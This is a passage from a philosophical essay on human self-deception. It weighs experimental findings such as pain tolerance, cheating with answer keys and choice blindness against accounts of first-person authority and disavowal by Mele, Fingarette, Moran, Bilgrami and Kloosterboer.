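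It is also uncertain whether a wish caused the change in tolerance. Most undergraduates presumably expect to have healthy hearts, and what people expect to feel can affect how much pain they feel. A student who assumed her heart was healthy would have expected her tolerance to change in the healthy direction, whatever she wanted. Howard Rachlin and Marvin Frankel, in another commentary on Mele's article, predict that hypochondriacs would shift their tolerance the opposite way because they value the benefits of being ill. That experiment would be worth doing, but it wouldn't separate the two explanations, because hypochondriacs also expect to be ill.

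Later research supports the basic finding without repeating the experiment exactly. In *Effort denial in self-deception*, Fernbach, Hagmayer and Sloman (2014) found that women changed their tolerance of pain when they thought it would reveal how good their skin would be in future. In a second experiment, people working on a search task treated their performance as a sign of self-control and misrepresented how much effort they had put in. Fernbach and colleagues suggest that people divide their belief between two explanations of their behavior, free choice and a cause outside their control, and give more weight to whichever suits them.

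If this is right, a woman who keeps her arm in the water needn't hide a firm belief that she is trying. She has some confidence that she is and some that she isn't, and a wish changes the balance. This favours biased belief over hidden knowledge, but the bias concerns her own conduct, where Fingarette and Marcus thought Mele's approach was weakest.

### When the feedback is vague

People can divide their belief in this way only if their situation leaves room for doubt. In *Self-deception requires vagueness*, Sloman, Fernbach and Hagmayer (2010) tested this with four experiments in which people tracked dots on a screen. The researchers told everyone to go as fast as possible. They also told some people that speed was a sign of above-average intelligence, and others that it was a sign of below-average intelligence.

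If people deliberately speed up to look clever, their speed is weak evidence of how clever they are. To take comfort from it, they have to treat it as something they observed about themselves rather than something they arranged. Sloman and colleagues expected this to be easier when people had only a vague idea of how they were doing. They found self-deception when the feedback used vague terms but not when it gave precise values.

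This fits Mele's account well, since a wish can more easily affect how someone interprets "quite fast" than how they read a number. A defender of Fingarette could reply that precise figures also leave less room for a cover story. The result doesn't settle the matter, because Sloman and colleagues varied what people could plausibly believe, not whether they would admit to something they already knew. But both theories have to allow that precise evidence makes self-deception harder. Ellen may find it easy to think she is doing well while her marks are in an unopened email, and much harder after her teacher has read her the number.

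### People who had the answers

Another kind of experiment examines how people interpret a success they didn't earn. *Temporal view of the costs and benefits of self-deception* (Chance, Norton and colleagues, 2011) reports four experiments on people who could cheat on a test. According to *The Effect of Negative Feedback on Positive Beliefs in Self-Deception*, participants answer ten general-knowledge questions, such as how many US states border Mexico, and one group has the answers printed at the bottom of the page. Everyone then predicts how they will do on a test of 100 similar questions, for which nobody will have the answers.

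The people with the answers scored better on the first test. They also predicted higher scores on the next one than people who had never had the answers, although they had good reason to expect no advantage. They seem to have attributed their higher scores to their own ability rather than to the answer key. Their predictions stayed inflated even when Chance and colleagues paid people for accurate predictions, so it is hard to dismiss them as boasting.

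Of the experiments on motivated error, this one gives the clearest support to biased belief. The participants had a reason to predict their scores accurately but overestimated them, and nothing suggests that they secretly expected lower scores. As one commentator told the Yale Daily News, researchers would still need to show that people also hold the accurate belief. Showing that the participants knew the answers had been on the page wouldn't be enough, because a person can know that and still believe they would have got most of them right anyway.

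That thought can arise without a wish, because people who have seen an answer tend to find it obvious and overestimate how likely they would have been to think of it. A participant could glance at the answer to check, feel that she had known it all along and honestly predict a high score. However, *The slow decay and quick revival of self-deception*, a 2015 follow-up by the same researchers, provides some evidence of a motive. The people who made inflated predictions tended to score high on a general measure of flattering self-deception.

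The follow-up also showed that people's predictions came down as they took further tests without the answers and learned their scores. But they were reluctant to adjust, and a new chance to see the answers quickly made them overconfident again. The researchers think people give more weight to feedback that flatters them than to feedback about what they can actually do.

It would be unwise to rest a theory of self-deception on these two papers without independent confirmation. Francesca Gino was an author of both, and in 2023 the researchers who run Data Colada, a blog about the reliability of behavioural science, said they had found evidence of fraud in papers of hers spanning more than a decade. Gino has denied wrongdoing. Neither paper on answer keys is among the four studies the researchers reported to Harvard, and the allegations don't show that anything is wrong with the data in either.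 But the researchers also said they believed many more of her papers contained fake data.

### Saying it to avoid admitting the opposite

Mijović-Prelec and Prelec begin with a doctoral student who had produced nothing in about six years. At a gathering of doctoral students, she announced that she would finish her dissertation within the year. A friend laughed and told her she would never finish it, and she threw her sherry in his face. She may have believed she would finish, partly because of her own confident talk. Or she may have understood her prospects quite well but felt compelled to say the opposite, and was angry with him for stating them openly.

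Their theory covers both possibilities. They distinguish a person's *deep* belief, which guides what she does and says, from the belief she states and the belief she experiences after stating it. People can't inspect their deep beliefs directly, so they infer them partly from their own actions. An action can therefore be attractive because of what it seems to reveal, apart from anything it achieves. The model adds the two kinds of value together:

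total value = ordinary value + λ × diagnostic value

The diagnostic value is the good or bad news people get about themselves from the action, and λ is the weight they give to that news. For the students with their arms in cold water, holding on hurt, so its ordinary value was negative, but its diagnostic value could be high.

The experiment that tests the theory is unusual because self-deception costs the participants money. Mijović-Prelec and Prelec showed 85 Princeton students 100 Korean characters that they couldn't read, and asked whether each looked more male or more female. Students earned two cents for each answer that matched the majority opinion of an earlier group. In the second phase, they guessed whether the next character would be male or female before seeing it, then classified it once it appeared. They earned two cents for each correct guess and each correct classification,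 but got no feedback.

Suppose a student guesses "male" and then sees a character she previously called female. If she calls it female again, she admits her guess was wrong. If she calls it male, she can think she guessed correctly, but she probably loses the two cents for classifying it. To strengthen the temptation to call it male, Mijović-Prelec and Prelec offered some students a $40 bonus for being among the three best guessers. They offered the others the same bonus for being among the three best classifiers.

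The model predicts when she will give in. Let *q* be the probability that the character is male according to her deep belief, *c* the value of a correct classification and *a* the value of a correct guess. Let *M* be the probability she would infer from hearing herself say "male", and *F* the probability she would infer from hearing herself say "female". After guessing "male", she will classify the character as male if

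*c* × (2*q* − 1) + λ*a* × (*M* − *F*) > 0.

Suppose a student's deep belief is that a character is only 40% likely to be male. If *c* is 1, calling it male has an expected cost of 0.2. Suppose also that she trusts what she says, so that saying "male" makes her 75% confident that it is male and saying "female" leaves her 25% confident. If λ is 0.3 and *a* is also 1, the good news is worth 0.3 × 0.5, or 0.15, so she gives the honest answer. If a bonus for guessing raises *a* to 2, the good news is worth 0.3, so she says "male".

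A student who knows that she always confirms her guesses would learn nothing from saying "male", and would be left with the 50% she started with. But saying "female" would still prove to her that she had guessed wrong, because she would have had no temptation to say it. So she may keep saying "male", even when she is certain that it is false, to avoid the one answer she would believe.

The results followed the predictions fairly closely. Students sometimes changed a classification that had agreed with their guess, for no apparent reason, and Mijović-Prelec and Prelec used these changes to estimate ordinary inconsistency. Among students competing for the classification bonus, 18.3% of answers changed to confirm the guess and 11.7% changed to contradict it. Among those competing for the guessing bonus, the figures were 23.4% and 8.6%. In the first group, 53% of students showed a statistically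 significant bias, compared with 73% in the second.

Students with a moderate bias became more confident after confirming a guess. Those with a strong bias didn't, although they confirmed 76% of their guesses, compared with the 50% expected by chance. They also confirmed them quickly, which is hard to explain if they were searching the character for signs that they had been right. They weren't careless either, since they were the most accurate group in the first phase, agreeing with the majority 66.2% of the time. Their accuracy fell to 62.8% in the second phase.

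Mele's account seems sufficient for the moderately biased students, because a wish had apparently biased their answers and those answers made them more confident. The strongly biased students kept giving their answers without gaining confidence from them. This is the closest any of these experiments comes to disavowal, and it makes these students more like the sherry-thrower who knew her prospects, or the official who denied being incompetent so that he wouldn't have to examine the evidence.

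The result still falls short of showing disavowal. Mijović-Prelec and Prelec infer that these students were more aware of their bias, but admit that they didn't measure awareness directly. They can't rule out that some students saw the characters differently after guessing. Misclassifying an unfamiliar character is also a very small thing to disown. Unlike Ellen, a student might have cheerfully admitted favouring her guesses if asked at the end.

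Christian Perring, another commentator on Mele's article, thinks that people are most likely to deceive themselves on purpose when they learn something very upsetting, and that ethical rules prevent psychologists from giving volunteers in experiments that kind of news. If he is right, psychologists who run such mild experiments are more likely to find the biases that Mele describes than the refusals that interested Fingarette.

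### Denial after brain damage

People who are ill sometimes face upsetting facts that experimenters can't create. After a stroke in the right half of the brain, some patients can't move their left arm but insist that they can. Neurologists call this *anosognosia*. The philosopher Neil Levy has argued that it is a real case of self-deception in which patients believe both that they are paralysed and that they aren't.

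The neurologist V. S. Ramachandran, in *Anosognosia in parietal lobe syndrome* (1995), described a patient who denied that her arm was paralysed. After he ran cold water into her left ear, which stimulates the organs of balance, she admitted the paralysis and said it had lasted for days. Later she denied it again. Since she could say how long it had lasted, her brain must have registered the paralysis while she was denying it. Fotopoulou and colleagues, in *Implicit awareness in anosognosia for hemiplegia* (2010), found subtler evidence of this. They asked paralysed patients to complete sentences with unrelated words. Patients who denied their paralysis were slower when the sentences concerned disability, as if the subject interfered with their answers.

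Such findings suggest that some of these patients have information they can't report. But slow answers, like sweating hands, could mean that disability disturbs a patient without her believing that she is disabled. Ramachandran also found evidence that the denials reflect real belief. He let patients choose between a simple task for one hand and a task for two hands that would earn them a better prize. They tended to choose the two-handed task, even after failing at it, as if they could use both arms. Their choice was much like the one Ellen's aunt offers her.

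Mijović-Prelec and Prelec describe a case that comes nearer to meeting Mele's challenge. After a right-sided stroke, a man seemed unaware of things on his left. The experimenters showed him displays and asked whether a target was present. When there was no target, he searched for a while and hesitantly said no. When the target was on his left, he also said no, but much faster, about as fast as he reported targets on his right. His response times in these two situations hardly overlapped. He apparently stopped searching because he had found the target, and then said it wasn't there.

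This is better evidence than a skin response, because deciding when to stop searching is something a person does. But it comes from one patient, and part of his visual system could have ended the search without his believing he had seen anything. Nothing suggests that he wanted the target to be absent, either. He probably had hidden information, and possibly hidden knowledge, but neither is enough for self-deception.

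Anosognosia raises the same doubt about motives. Patients deny paralysis less often when the damage is to the left half of the brain, which affects the right side of the body, though a paralysed right arm is presumably just as distressing. Some of the difference may arise because left-sided damage often impairs speech, which makes denial harder to detect. Still, a wish to be well can't be the whole explanation if so much depends on where the damage is. It is also unclear whether these patients are refusing to acknowledge the paralysis, since they may have lost the ability to become aware of it.

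Fingarette drew on research with another group of patients, whose surgeons had cut the main bundle of nerves between the halves of the brain to control epilepsy. In most people, speech depends on the left half, which receives visual information from the right of where they are looking. The right half receives visual information from the left and controls the left hand. After the operation, a patient may therefore respond with the left hand to something he says he hasn't seen.

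Michael Gazzaniga and Joseph LeDoux describe the best-known example in *The Integrated Mind* (1978). They showed a patient's left hemisphere a chicken's claw and his right hemisphere a snowy scene. His right hand then chose a chicken from a set of pictures, and his left hand chose a shovel. When they asked him why, he said that the claw went with the chicken, and he at once invented a reason for the shovel, saying without any sign of doubt that you need one to clean out the chicken shed.

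Such research understandably appealed to Fingarette. The patient acts intelligently on something he can't put into words, and his speech about the chicken shed resembles a cover story. But the half of his brain that speaks never received the information about the snow, so he isn't refusing to mention it, and he has nothing to gain by hiding it. If he knows about the snow at all, surgery has taken away his ability to say so. The case shows that people can act intelligently on something they can't report, as Fingarette's account requires, but not that they can bring about this separation themselves.

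Later findings make it risky to describe these patients as two people, one of whom can't talk. In *Split brain: divided perception but undivided consciousness* (2017), Pinto and colleagues tested two patients who could report, in speech or with either hand, when something appeared on either side of their vision, but couldn't compare things on opposite sides. Other researchers suspect that one half of the brain was giving the other subtle cues, for instance by small movements. The explanation of the shovel was invented however that dispute turns out, but any argument from that case to a second self inside ordinary people depends on the outcome.

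### Wrong reasons without a motive

People with healthy brains also invent reasons, even when they have nothing to protect. *Telling more than we can know* (1977) describes a stall where Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson asked 52 shoppers to choose the best of four pairs of nylon stockings and say why. The pairs were identical, but the shoppers chose the rightmost pair almost four times as often as the leftmost. None of them mentioned its position as a reason. They talked about the quality of the stockings, and nearly all of them said no when asked whether the position could have influenced them.

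There is no reason to think that the shoppers knew about the effect and hid it from themselves. Nisbett and Wilson argue that people often can't observe what caused a choice, so they cite a reason that seems plausible. The evidence here is somewhat weaker than it looks, because "It was on the right" would be a strange reason for preferring a stocking. Perhaps the last pair they examined did feel smoother to them, and they truthfully said so. They would then have been wrong about why it felt smoother, but not about what they had in mind when they chose.

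In *Failure to detect mismatches between intention and outcome in a simple decision task* (2005), Petter Johansson, Lars Hall and colleagues found that people sometimes give reasons for a choice they never made. They showed 120 participants 15 pairs of photographs of women's faces. For each pair, participants pointed to the face they found more attractive, took the photograph and explained their choice. On three trials, the experimenter used a card trick to hand them the photograph they had rejected.

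Participants detected no more than 26% of the switches, even counting those they mentioned only afterwards. The rest of the time, they explained why they had preferred a face they had just turned down. Some cited features that only the wrong face had, such as earrings. Johansson and colleagues compared these explanations with the ones people gave for their real choices, and found no clear difference in how specific, emotional or certain they were. The researchers called the effect *choice blindness*. They later found it with jam and tea in a supermarket, where shoppers also missed most of the switches.

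A man who praises the earrings on the wrong photograph has taken the photograph in his hand as evidence of what he chose, and explained the choice as he might explain a friend's. He isn't deceiving himself in Mele's sense, because no wish has biased him. He also isn't disavowing anything or hiding an aim, and Marcus wouldn't have to say that the man knew better all along.

Sincere people misreport the causes of their behaviour even when the truth wouldn't trouble them, so self-deception isn't the only possible explanation for the denials in the cold-water experiment. Some of the 29 students who told Quattrone and Tversky that they hadn't tried to change their tolerance may have been wrong in the same way as the shoppers. To show that a motive affected what the students said, as well as how long they held out, Quattrone and Tversky would have needed a group with no stake in the result. The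 denials of those worried about their hearts would look much more like self-deception if students who thought that tolerance revealed only their blood type had changed theirs as much and admitted it more often.

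## What a person does in reporting their own state

The shoppers in Nisbett and Wilson's experiment gave poor explanations of why they had chosen a pair of stockings, but if one of them had said that she liked the pair, nobody would have doubted her. People ordinarily take each other's word about what they think, want and feel, without asking for evidence. If Ruth says that her brother is in Lisbon, a friend can reasonably ask how she knows, but it would be bizarre to ask her that when she says she would like some tea.

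Philosophers call this special standing *first-person authority*. People can have it and still be wrong about themselves. Philosophers have modelled reports about oneself on a meteorologist's forecast, a host's announcement, and a yawn. A meteorologist has authority about tomorrow's weather because she has better information than most people, and she would lose it if someone else built a better instrument. A host has authority about when dinner starts without having investigated the question, because her saying "eight o'clock" settles it, and her guests may complain if dinner isn't ready by then. A yawn shows that someone is tired, and a person can yawn without first finding out that they are tired.

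Suppose Ruth's brother Tom missed their mother's funeral because the airline cancelled his flight. A month later a friend asks Ruth about it, and she says, "I am not angry with my brother." She isn't trying to mislead anyone. But she hasn't returned Tom's calls since the funeral, and she slams drawers when her husband mentions him. If she is in fact angry, each model gives a different account of what has gone wrong with her report.

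### Reading off a state

On the detection view, Ruth is like the meteorologist. Her anger is separate from her report of it, and the report's value depends on its accuracy. Vaaja (2014), in *Expressivism, Self-Knowledge, and Describing One's Experiences*, follows the philosopher David Finkelstein in calling such accounts "detectivist". He contrasts them with "constitutivist" accounts, on which people's judgements about their own states help to make those states what they are. Detection might work through some inner sense or, as Carruthers thinks, through interpreting evidence such as inner speech. Either way, Ruth's friend trusts her because she is well placed to know, since she can observe herself all day and hears thoughts that nobody else hears.

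Her denial is then a misreading of her own state. She noticed that her jaw was tight and attributed it to grief or lack of sleep. A wish may have biased her interpretation, in which case she is much like Funkhouser's self-deceiver, who is wrong about her own mind. She needs better evidence, which her husband could supply by showing her the list of missed calls.

This view explains why friends sometimes know a person's state better than the person does. But Richard Moran argues in *Authority and Estrangement* (2001) that even perfect detection would leave something out. Imagine that Ruth had instant and infallible awareness of all her attitudes. She would know that she was angry with Tom much as a mind reader might know that a stranger was. She could still ask whether Tom had done anything to be angry about, and her answer might not change her anger.

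A defender of detection can reply that this Ruth knows every fact about her anger but lacks the ability to bring her feelings into line with her judgement. That is reasonable, but the defender then concedes that a person can report her anger with complete accuracy and still be only a spectator of it.

### Answering by looking at the world

Moran's account starts from an observation he takes from Roy Edgley and Gareth Evans. If someone asks whether you think there will be a third world war, you think about armies and treaties, not about yourself. Moran calls the question "Do I believe that *p*?" *transparent* to the question "Is *p* true?", meaning a person answers both by considering the same reasons.

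It is puzzling that this should work, as Moran (2004), in *Replies to Heal, Reginster, Wilson, and Lear*, acknowledges. What happened last week is one matter, and what somebody now believes about it is another. His explanation has four steps:

1. A question about what a person believes is a question about that person, whereas the question whether *p* is true usually isn't.
2. A person may answer the first by considering the second only if their assessment of the reasons for and against *p* determines what they believe.
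3. People who are making up their minds have to assume that it does. Otherwise they could reach a conclusion and still wonder what they believed.
4. As long as this assumption is correct, they can say what they believe without observing themselves.

This explains why Ruth can use the method on herself but her friend can't use it on her. Studying the airline's timetable won't tell the friend what Ruth believes, because the friend's conclusions don't determine Ruth's beliefs. It also explains why Ruth's report commits her to a claim about Tom as well as describing her state of mind. If she says, "I believe Tom couldn't have got there," and the friend finds a later flight with empty seats, Ruth can't reply that she was only describing her state of mind. G. E. Moore noticed that it is odd to say "It's raining, but I don't believe that it is." The sentence could be true, since people are often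 unaware of the rain, but nobody can sensibly assert it. On Moran's view, the speaker takes a position on the weather and then speaks of her own belief as if it were unrelated to that position.

With anger, the corresponding question is whether Tom has done anything to be angry about. Ruth thinks about the cancelled flight, sees that it wasn't his fault and says she isn't angry. If all goes well, any anger she had fades when she sees this, and her report is true.

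Moran uses a patient in psychoanalysis to illustrate how this can fail. Suppose Ruth sees an analyst, who points out the calls, the drawers and a dream in which she locked Tom out of the house. The evidence convinces her. "I must be angry with him," she says, and she means it. But when she thinks about Tom, she finds nothing to blame him for. She can attribute anger to herself, as the analyst does, but she can't express that anger by saying she has it. Moran calls this *estrangement*. More evidence won't help, because she already accepts what the evidence shows. She needs to reconnect her anger with what she thinks of Tom, so that considering whether it is fair can affect it.

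Moran calls a report made in the committed way an "avowal", a third meaning of the word besides Audi's and Fingarette's. A person who avows anger in Moran's sense speaks as someone who thinks there is something to be angry about, but a person can avow anger in Fingarette's sense while thinking the anger unfair.

### What one feels and what one ought to feel

Ruth's original denial is a problem for Moran because she arrived at it by his method. She considered what Tom had done, judged correctly that he couldn't help it and reported that she wasn't angry, though she was. She seems to have learned from the method what she ought to feel, not what she did feel. The same can happen with beliefs. A manager reviews a new colleague's record, concludes that she is perfectly competent and says that he believes it, but he keeps checking all her figures and nobody else's.

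Moran never claimed that the method was infallible. He says that people have to achieve transparency, and that they have authority only to the extent that their reasons determine their attitudes. Ruth's don't, so she has no special authority on this subject. This answer is consistent, but it gives her no way to tell whether her reasons determine her attitude. Thinking harder about the flight won't show her whether she is still angry. For that she needs evidence about herself, which is what she would look for on the detection view. Moran therefore gives a much better account of what first-person authority is than of how people can know when they have it.

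Another objection to Moran's account is that it fits only some of the mind. Jane Heal points out that people are passive towards many of their beliefs, and that to a considerable extent "we have our minds formed for us". Moran replies with the example of looking round his kitchen. He can't help believing that the things he sees are there, but only because he has no reason to distrust his eyes. If he knew he was in an experiment with illusions, he might not believe what he seemed to see. So a belief can depend on reasons even if the person never deliberated about it.

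That reply works for perception but not for habits. Ruth can't learn whether she interrupts people by considering whether she should. Only some feelings respond to reasons. Her anger would probably end if she learned that Tom had been at the funeral after all, standing at the back, but no argument would make her less hungry. In *Replies to Critics*, Moran (2007) accepts that some attitudes may not be open to deliberation at all, and that people would then have no first-person authority about them.

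He also distinguishes two ways of being passive. Someone can take a pill and wait for it to work, or they can let a feeling carry them along for a while to see what sense it makes. The second might help Ruth. If she let herself be angry, she might find that the flight had little to do with it, and that she minded having nursed their mother for four years while Tom sent postcards. Her mistake would then have been to consider the wrong grievance. This partly helps Moran, since her anger would turn out to have reasons, but she could find them only by starting from the feeling.

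### Voicing a state

The third model comes from a suggestion by Ludwig Wittgenstein. According to Feyaerts and Vanheule in *Expression and the Unconscious*, he invites us to treat "I'm in pain" as a verbal expression of pain, more like a groan than a description based on observation. Finkelstein writes in *Expression and the Inner* that saying "I'm happy this morning" may likewise be akin to smiling. Nobody asks a smiling person how they know they are happy, and on this view it is just as misguided to ask someone who says they are happy. Tumulty notes that Finkelstein uses expression to distinguish conscious from unconscious states, whereas Dorit Bar-On uses it to explain what is distinctive about what people say about their own present states.

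However, "I'm angry" is true or false, unlike a groan. Ruth's husband contradicts her when he says, "Yes, you are." She can also reason that if she is angry, she had better wait before writing to Tom. Moran rejects any expressive view on which such statements report nothing, but he agrees that a statement can both report and express. A driver who shouts that the brakes don't work states a fact and shows that he is frightened. *Expression and Meaning* likewise attributes the objection to a mistaken idea of expressive behaviour. Bar-On's own version separates the act of speaking, which can express anger as directly as a scowl does, from the sentence, which is true or false like anyone else's. This distinction seems enough to answer the objection.

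On the expressive view, Ruth is angry and shows it by slamming drawers, but she can't show it by saying that she is angry. The view can also distinguish two admissions that use nearly the same words. A patient who says evenly, "It seems I'm angry with my brother," is passing on information, while someone who bursts out, "I'm so angry with him!" is venting her anger.

This account explains denials less well. "I am not angry" reports the absence of a state, and no gesture expresses the absence of anger the way a smile expresses happiness. Ruth's words may express her affection for Tom or her wish for peace, but then her denial is sincere because of a state other than the one it is about, and the comparison with smiling no longer gives her friend a reason to believe it.

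The expressive view does have one clear advantage over Moran's. Ruth could shout, "You should have been there!" before deciding whether it was fair. In *Ethical Development and the Varieties of Self-Knowledge*, Mejia-Rivas (2016) contrasts Moran with Jonathan Lear, who holds that people know a state in the first-person way if they can express it in ascribing it to themselves. Mejia-Rivas argues that the two accounts are complementary, because expressing a state brings out patterns of thought that have been interfering with a person's life, and the person's judgement can then begin to change those patterns. This order makes sense for Ruth, because if she had to settle whether her anger was justified before she could voice it, she might keep deciding that it wasn't and never find out about the postcards.

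### Beliefs as commitments

Akeel Bilgrami defends a much stronger form of authority than Moran does. In *Précis of Self-Knowledge and Resentment* (2010), he claims that people who believe they hold a certain belief always do hold it, even if they are deceiving themselves. This claim depends on an ambiguity he finds in words like "belief" and "desire". A desire to smoke may be a *disposition*, an urge that tends to make someone reach for a cigarette, or a *commitment*, the thought that they ought to smoke. If a person never acts on a supposed disposition, even in suitable conditions, that casts doubt on whether they have it. But they can often fail to live up to a commitment and still have it, provided they would accept criticism for failing and try to do better.

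Bilgrami's example is a woman who believes that she believes her health is fine, although her friends can see that she is anxious about it. The simplest diagnosis is Funkhouser's, that she is wrong about what she believes. Bilgrami rejects it. In his view she really does believe that she is healthy, and she also has a conflicting belief, that she is or might be sick, of which she is unaware. He argues as follows:

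1. What she says expresses a belief about her own mind only if she says it sincerely.
2. She is sincere only if, on realising that she wasn't living up to what she said, she would accept criticism and try to do better.
3. To be ready to do these things is also to have the commitment.
4. So if she speaks sincerely, she has the commitment, and her belief about her own mind is true.

The second step sets a high standard for sincerity. Ellen isn't trying to mislead her friend about biology, but when someone mentions the unopened email, she says that the teacher fusses. If this shows that she isn't prepared to accept criticism, Bilgrami has to say that her claim to believe she is doing well was never sincere. She would then avoid being wrong about her own mind only because she had no belief about it. He can answer that her readiness to accept criticism depends on how she would respond if she recognised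 her failure, which she hasn't. But self-deceivers work to avoid that recognition, so it is very hard to show that any of them lacks the readiness he requires.

Bilgrami's conclusion also applies only to beliefs and desires understood as commitments, which is less than a listener might hope for. Ruth may be committed to the belief that Tom did nothing wrong, and she can say so with the authority Bilgrami gives her, but that doesn't tell her husband what he wants to know about the drawers.

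Bilgrami also holds that we are justified in resenting people only for states they know they have. Krista Lawlor objected in a review that when self-deceived people hurt someone out of spite, we blame them for the spite and not only for their ignorance. Bilgrami agrees that we often do, but thinks we aren't justified. If Bilgrami is right, Paul's sister can't justly resent Paul's envy until he knows about it. Fingarette thought disavowal reduces responsibility without removing it, so on his view she still has some grounds for complaint.

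### Failing to live up to what one says

The idea of commitment looks least promising when applied to what matters most to people. Schwitzgebel says that he values family over work, but he leaves home early, returns late and takes more pleasure in his growing prestige than in his son's successes at school. He concludes that people tend to know their most important attitudes poorly, because these consist in patterns of conduct and not in what people sincerely say. In *Substantial Self-Knowledge and the Necessity of Avowal*, Kloosterboer (2022) accepts that someone who puts no effort into her job and doesn't mind how it goes doesn't care about it, whatever she says. But Kloosterboer denies that observing one's conduct can replace committing oneself.

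Kloosterboer's first argument concerns Katherine, Lawlor's example of a woman who wonders whether she wants another child. Katherine lingers over the memory of holding a newborn, and feels something that could be envy when an acquaintance announces a pregnancy. Lawlor thinks Katherine can infer the desire from such promptings. Kloosterboer asks how Katherine knows that the feeling is envy, and that it reveals a deep desire and not just a bad mood. She can't learn this from the feeling alone. To decide what it signifies, she must at some point stop treating her thoughts as data and judge what is worth wanting.

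This argument shows that nobody can treat their whole mind as evidence, but not that a person must commit herself to the particular attitude she is trying to discover. Katherine's husband could also distinguish a bad mood from a lasting desire, by noticing whether she still slows down outside the toy shop in March. Both he and Katherine have to use judgement to interpret the evidence, but neither has to endorse wanting a child in order to conclude that she wants one.

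The second argument is better. If a man gets up to make green tea and makes lapsang souchong, an onlooker can't tell whether he has made a mistake or changed his mind, and has to ask him. Similarly, Schwitzgebel's long hours might show that he doesn't value his family most, or that he does and is failing to live up to that value. Kloosterboer thinks that anyone who finds both possibilities plausible needs the notion of a commitment, because people can fail to live up to a value only if they hold it. She adds that there is no fixed standard for how a person with a given value behaves. A woman who wants to spend her life with her husband has to find out over the years, partly by talking to him, how much doubt and anger are compatible with wanting that.

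Kloosterboer is right that these are different failures, but the distinction is also very convenient for a self-deceiver. Schwitzgebel could fail his family for twenty years and call each missed dinner a lapse. Kloosterboer guards against this in two ways. Someone who neglects a thing completely doesn't count as caring about it, and people have to negotiate with others about whether their conduct is good enough, so the opinion of Schwitzgebel's wife would matter a good deal.

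Ruth's sentence is open to the same abuse. "I am not angry with my brother" may describe how she feels, in which case it is false. It may also mean that she has resolved not to hold the funeral against him, in which case the missed calls show only that she is finding it difficult. Both are ordinary things to say, but she abuses the sentence if she means it as a resolution whenever someone mentions the calls and as a description the rest of the time.

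### Which failure is disavowal

Disavowal involves refusal, so a plain misreading doesn't count. If Ruth had merely mistaken anger for tiredness, the list of missed calls would interest her, and she might say, "So that's what it is," but self-deceivers seldom welcome this sort of help.

Estrangement is closer, since Ruth's anger is cut off from her judgement much as Paul's envy was from his. But the estranged patient admits she is angry, while someone who disavows her anger denies it. The two conditions also end differently. Casey Doyle, whom Kloosterboer quotes, often feels afraid when his plane takes off. He knows flying is safe and wishes he weren't frightened, yet the fear makes some sense to him, and he feels it as his own view of the flight. Ruth could be angry in the same way, and tell Tom, "I've been angry with you since the funeral, and I don't think it's fair." She would be accepting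 the anger as hers, which is all Fingarette asks, but she wouldn't be endorsing it, which Moran requires.

The expressive view best describes what is missing from Ruth's denial. She is angry and shows it in other ways, but she doesn't say so. A shy man might never mention his anger either, but he would admit to it if someone asked. To count as disavowal, Ruth's silence must also involve the refusal Fingarette describes and a reason for it, perhaps that she thinks of herself as the one who holds the family together.

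Suppose the analyst has now convinced her, and she tells Tom, "Apparently I'm angry with you." Her statement is sincere and true, but Georges Rey would still call her self-deceived. He describes an "educated neurotic" who knows enough psychology to correctly ascribe a repressed attitude to himself, but who can't endorse it. Moran hesitates to call this deception, since the person no longer believes anything false about himself, though he agrees that the attitude may remain repressed. Moran seems right to hesitate over the word "deception", but a person can stop being deceived without becoming honest.

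Whether Ruth has become honest depends on how she is using "apparently". If she is only indicating how she found out about her anger, she is being scrupulous, and faking a fury she can't feel would be less honest. If she is reporting the anger as she would a high temperature, as something she doesn't have to answer for, she is still refusing to accept it as her own. She can learn of her anger from evidence and still take responsibility for it. Moran approves of Heal's example of someone deciding whether to take on a burdensome task, who remembers with shame how he failed before and considers whether people can rely on him this time. He is looking at himself as an outsider would, and it is the responsible thing to do. Ruth, not trusting herself to be fair to Tom, could likewise ask a cousin to divide up their mother's belongings.

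But people can also use either point of view to evade the other, as Moran observes in discussing Sartre's account of bad faith. One of Sartre's examples is a gambler who has resolved to stop. If he tells his wife to forget his record because he has made up his mind, he uses his commitment to avoid the evidence. If he tells her that she knows his record as well as he does and can work out the odds herself, he uses the evidence to avoid the commitment. Ruth avoids the evidence if she announces that she has forgiven Tom and won't discuss the calls. She avoids the commitment if she tells him that, according to her analyst, he should expect her to be cold for some time.

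## When a sincere self-report can be trusted

Deciding whether to believe a denial like Ruth's is harder when the denial concerns what the speaker is trying to do. Nora and Victor own a bookshop. In September Nora moves their weekly meeting about orders to Tuesday morning, when Victor drives his father to dialysis. Victor finds someone else to drive. Two weeks later she moves the meeting to Thursday evening, when he teaches a class. He asks whether she is trying to push him out of the business, and she says, "I'm not trying to push you out."

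### Four ways to be wrong

Suppose she is trying to push him out. She may be lying, because she wants his half of the shop and expects him to hire a lawyer if he finds out.

She may have misread her own motive. The meetings have gone faster without Victor, and she may have inferred from this that she moved them to make them faster, much as Nisbett and Wilson's shoppers inferred that they had chosen stockings for their quality. In that case, her mistake doesn't come from a wish to believe it. Anscombe would deny that people can be wrong about their own aims in this way, but if Carruthers is right, they can. It is easier to accept that people misread their feelings, as when someone mistakes anger for tiredness.

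She may have a biased belief. She wants to think of herself as a fair partner, so she dwells on the meetings Victor attended, forgets why she moved the others, and concludes that she has never tried to exclude him.

Or she may be disavowing her aim. Victor lent her the money for the shop after her divorce, and she can't bear to be someone who would do this to him. She goes on pushing him out but refuses to accept it as something she is doing. Her denial, like Gil's, is then neither a lie nor honest.

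More than one of these may be true of her. After months of repeating a cover story, she may come to believe it, and Fingarette never ruled out that people who disavow something also have false beliefs about it. The four are still worth separating because different things should change her answer in each case.

| Fault | What should change her answer | What to look for |
|---|---|---|
| Lie | Taking away what she gains by it | She plans around the truth and tells it to someone else |
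| Misreading | Better evidence about herself | The evidence interests her, and she doesn't avoid it |
| Biased belief | Lower stakes | She has a reason ready for everything, and judges other people by a different standard |
| Disavowal | Making the truth bearable to own | She avoids the subject even when alone, while her conduct keeps adjusting to the aim |

Lower stakes make a sincere self-report easier to trust because, on Mele's account, people demand more evidence for a conclusion when wrongly accepting it would hurt them more. If Nora wrongly concluded that she had betrayed Victor, her oldest friend, she would suffer for nothing. If she had met him only last year, she would have less reason to resist the conclusion and might read her diary more fairly.

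Victor could test some of these explanations by telling Nora that he has been hoping to retire and would sell her his half at whatever price an accountant sets. This gives her no new evidence about herself, so if she has simply misread her reasons, she should keep misreading them. But she no longer gains anything by lying, and the truth is much easier to admit. If she now says that she has wanted him gone since the summer, she was probably either lying or disavowing before. Her actions in the summer may show which. If she was lying, she knew her aim and could plan for it, so she might have written to her bank about a loan to buy him out. If Fingarette is right, someone who disavows an aim is bad at this sort of long-range planning.

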